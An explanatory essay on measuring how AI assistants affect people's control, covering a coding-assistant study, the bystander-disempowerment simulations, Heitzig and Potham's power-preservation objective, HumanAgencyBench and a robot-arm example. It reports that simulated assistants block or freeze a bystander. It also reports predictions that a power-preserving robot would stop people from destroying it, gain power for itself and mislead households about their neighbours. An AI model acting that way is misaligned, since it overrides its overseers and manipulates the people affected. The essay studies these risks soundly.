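Suppose a program adds up a list of numbers, and the cut falls just after "for i in range(". The probabilities here are invented.

| Next piece of the program | Its probability | Probability of everything so far |
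|---|---|---|
| len(nums) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ): and a new line | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| total | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| += nums[i] | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| a new line starting with "if" | 0.20 | 0.04 |

At η = 0.32, the training example ends after the second piece, so the assistant learns to finish the line that starts the loop and let the programmer decide what the loop does. At η = 4, the limit is 2^−4, or about 6%, and the example continues through "total += nums[i]", so the assistant learns to make that decision for her.

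The rule is only a rough guide to which choices matter. A step that is hard to predict doesn't always carry much information about the finished program. For example, whether the programmer calls her variable "total" or "s" is hard to guess but makes no difference to what the program does. A predictable step can also be wrong for her. If 95% of programs sort a list in ascending order, the assistant will learn to do the same, and a programmer who wants descending order has to notice and reject the suggestion.

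### What the tests of the coding assistant measured

Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant on 554 programming-contest problems, with a large language model playing the programmer. With Gemma 3 as the programmer and a small Llama model as the assistant, 17.6% of the programs passed all their tests, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative version of the assistant. The abstract of the October 2025 version reports an average gain of 192% over a more conventionally trained assistant, but the abstract of the version published at the ICML conference in 2026 omits this figure. The tables suggest a smaller average gain of about 117% with Gemma 3 as the programmer and 98% with another model, compared with assistants trained to write the next 20 tokens (words or parts of words). The tables have no row for a programmer working alone, so they don't show whether the new assistant helped or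 only got in the way less than the others.

In the user study, 18 people each spent 25 minutes on a small Python problem alone, then 15 minutes on it with each of two assistants. One was the new assistant, and the other was the same Llama model without the extra training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | New assistant | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
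| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The new assistant therefore made 38% fewer suggestions and had a 31% higher acceptance rate. But people accepted about 17 of its suggestions each, compared with about 21 from the other assistant.

Fourteen of the 18 people said they would enjoy the new assistant more in practice. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives 0.03. Eleven found the new assistant's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance, and 17 said they had deleted its work less often.

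In the questionnaire, people compared the two assistants only on relevance, deletions and enjoyment, so the study didn't measure felt control. It couldn't measure real control either, because everyone working on a problem had the same specification. Ellis and colleagues think people liked having the easy work done for them while they kept the interesting part. That is plausible, but people may just prefer shorter and less frequent interruptions. A third assistant that stopped at random points, with suggestions matched in number and length, would help separate these explanations.

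The researchers also used approval to choose which assistant to test. They had used η = 0.32 with the simulated programmers, but chose η = 4 for the user study because people in a pilot tended to prefer it. People may well like an assistant that takes a few decisions for them, so the setting they prefer may not be the one that gives them most control.

One of the two problems was a game in which a player who steps into lava loses. To test real control, an evaluator could give half the participants that rule and tell the other half that lava sends the player back to the start. An assistant that has learned what programs usually do may write "Game Over" for both groups. The contingency (ΔP) between the assigned rule and the finished game would measure how often people get the rule they were given.

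### When helping one person disempowers another

An assistant can also increase its user's control while reducing someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a small grid with boxes in the way. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as "disempowered" if it had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each set of abilities.

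| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on it. In another, it froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise to remove. The empowerment-trained ones already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so they had less to gain from freezing the bystander.

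Most of these percentages are hard to interpret. The definition counts any drop in empowerment, however small, so an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander could still score near 50%. The percentages also depend on the baseline, which was an assistant that moved boxes at random. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant counted as "disempowering" the bystander because it left the box in place, while random moves would sometimes have opened the way. The bystander was no worse off than with no assistant. These problems are much less likely to explain the 96% figure.

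Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result.

Their everyday example is a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager. An evaluator could also give the manager's colleagues meetings to arrange, and measure how often they succeed with and without her assistant running.

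### Options people don't want or can't use

An assistant can give people too many options. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that an assistant maximising ordinary empowerment would offer as many options as possible, because the calculation doesn't account for human error. Their measure of power, which adds up success rates raised to an exponent ζ, does. People make more mistakes when they have many options, so beyond some number, adding more lowers the score.

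Suppose a woman is 20 times as likely to pick the item she wants as any other particular item. The highest-scoring menu then has (20 − 1)/(ζ − 1) items. Heitzig and Potham favour an exponent ζ of 2, which gives 19 items. She would get the item she wants 20/38, or 53%, of the time from that menu, compared with 83% from a menu of five. Most people would probably choose the shorter menu. Setting ζ to 5 shortens the menu to about five items, but a high exponent causes another problem. In the joystick example, an exponent of 3 was enough for the assistant that always goes left to score higher than no assistant.

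Their answer covers people who choose badly from long menus. Others choose well enough but would rather not. An assistant can add "you decide" to the menu for them, and they give up little control by picking it if they can still overrule the result.

People can also have influence without understanding how to use it. Someone who doesn't know which of two unlabelled buttons brings water still has a full bit of empowerment, and if she presses them at random, she has a full bit of effective empowerment too. In a forum discussion of the 2020 paper *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, a commenter suggested instead measuring people's average ability to achieve goals, counting only strategies they could discover. Heitzig and Potham do something similar by building a model of human behaviour into their measure, which then depends heavily on that model's accuracy. If the model assumes that a programmer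 understands code she has merely accepted, the measure will include control she can't use.

### Preserving power across people and time

Heitzig and Potham propose that an AI system should estimate how well each person, not only its user, could attain a wide range of possible goals, combine these estimates across people and over time, and favour actions that keep the total high. The system would not always take the top-scoring action, because the measure will miss some aspects of power.

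They combine people's power, I, using

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where a higher ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. Suppose a care-home robot can leave a resident and a carer with 1 bit of power each, or give the carer 3 bits and the resident none. With ξ = 1, the equal split scores 0 and the unequal one −0.17, so the robot prefers the equal split although it has fewer bits in total. With ξ = 2, taking one person's only bit is never worthwhile, however much three others with 1 bit each would gain. The formula for combining power over time similarly discourages giving people a lot of power now and very little later.

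Heitzig and Potham work out how such a robot would behave in simple situations. It would sometimes ask for confirmation, because people give orders by mistake. If people make this mistake 10% of the time and each step of delay makes the result worth 1% less, one confirmation raises the value of giving an order from 0.89 to 0.96. A second confirmation lowers that value slightly, so the robot asks once. It would also make commitments, since people can plan better when they know what it will do.

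Other predictions are less reassuring. The robot would usually let people pause it but would often stop them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. It might gain more power for itself than it gives to people. Heitzig and Potham also warn that it might give people false beliefs about each other when the truth would leave everyone less able to reach their goals. For example, during a drought it could falsely tell every household that all the neighbours are saving water, so that everyone saves and the supply lasts. People would keep more options, but the robot would be manipulating their choices.

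The paper suggests penalising the robot when people's beliefs about each other differ from its own. But it leaves open whether such side effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total power as the formula measures it. An evaluator who thinks control requires knowing what one's choices will do should count the deception as a loss. The paper has proofs about small examples but no experiments, and it calls for independent attempts to make the approach fail.

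### Scoring how assistants behave

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether chatbots behave in ways that should support people's agency. It covers six behaviours, using 3,000 requests from imaginary users that language models wrote and checked. The averages below are for 20 assistants.

| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
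| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 12.8% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of something like money | 41.6% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 30.7% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer | 38.7% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 30.5% |
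| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 37.2% |

Another language model grades each reply by starting at 10 and deducting points. In one test, a statistics student asked for help understanding why a measure of fit kept falling, but didn't want a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replied with questions and a suggested experiment, and scored 10. Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer, lost points for that and three related faults, and scored 0.

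Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 23.3%. A later version of the paper covers 25 models and again finds low-to-moderate support for agency. The averages in the table come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how current assistants perform.

Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people grade 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the main grading model agreed with the average human score at 0.58. Individual people agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for a panel of people, but people disagree considerably about which replies have these faults.

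Some of the behaviours can also reduce real control as defined here. A user who has thought about a decision and wants the assistant to make it will get a worse result from one that always refuses. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users may reasonably prefer low-scoring assistants. For example, an expert who knows her request is ambiguous may want a quick best guess instead of a question. The researchers discourage people from treating the benchmark as an objective measure of agency or a score to maximise.

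### Supportive replies and actual control

A supportive reply doesn't guarantee the person more control. Suppose an assistant asks, "Do you want to accept or decline?" and then drafts an acceptance whatever the user answers. A test that scores only the assistant's first reply would give it full marks for asking. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) points out that the Flourishing AI Benchmark, another test of how AI affects people, also relies on single messages.

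Supportive behaviour can be fragile too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9% on asking clarifying questions, far above the average, but its score dropped when almost anything was added to the request, even a word limit. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when AI agents should ask before acting, found that every model stopped to ask less often when it was acting than when it was judging proposed actions. It also found that a policy can score well while ignoring what has changed, much as the assistant that always goes left succeeds 80% of the time.

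Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomised trials of these behaviours. One trial could give people either an assistant that asks clarifying questions or the same assistant with the questions switched off. Before each task, participants would record what they wanted. After a month, the researchers would compare how often each group got what it wanted, how long that took and how well participants did without the assistant. If the questions made no difference to these results, a high benchmark score for asking them would be a poor reason to choose an assistant.

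### Choosing when the measures disagree

Suppose the man with weak hands tries three robot arms. He wants water 80% of the time and coffee 20% of the time, and when an arm makes a mistake, it brings him the other drink. The figures are invented.

| | Gets water when he wants it | Gets coffee when he wants it | Overall success | ΔP | Felt control (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 99% | 60% | 91% | 0.59 | 60 |
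| Arm 2 | 88% | 88% | 88% | 0.76 | 50 |
| Arm 3 | 85% | 45% | 77% | 0.30 | 80 |

Arm 1 has the highest success rate, arm 2 gives him the most control over his drink, and arm 3 feels best. Averaging the three measures would hide what he gains and loses with each arm.

Arm 3 is the easiest to reject as an everyday aid because it is worse than the other two at bringing either drink. He may still have reasons to want it, but he should know how often it brings the wrong drink. His high rating is concerning if it means he won't check.

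The choice between arms 1 and 2 depends on how bad each kind of failure is. Arm 1 fails less often, so it is better if missing a coffee bothers him as much as missing a water, but arm 2 is better if missing a coffee is more than about 1.6 times as bad. Either choice is reasonable for drinks, but if the rarer request is "stop" or "cancel the order", a failure could easily be 100 times as bad, and the evaluator should set a minimum success rate for that request before looking at any averages.

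If two arms give similar real control, felt control is a good reason to choose one over the other, because he has to live with the one he gets. If he chooses arm 2, the evaluator should find out why it feels worse. It may visibly correct his hand or respond late. Smoother movement or a clearer signal that the arm has registered his choice might raise his rating without changing which drink arrives. The evaluator should then repeat the test with assigned drinks, in case the change has made the arm less responsive.

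The arm's effects on other people need a separate check. If arm 2 is better for him but blocks the carer's way to another resident, we can't judge from his results whether that is acceptable, and the carer and the other resident should have a say. Otherwise the final choice should usually be his, after he has tried the arms and seen the success rate for each drink. He may prefer arm 1 because he rarely cares about coffee and hates waiting for water. Choosing it for that reason is also a form of control, provided he can change his mind later.
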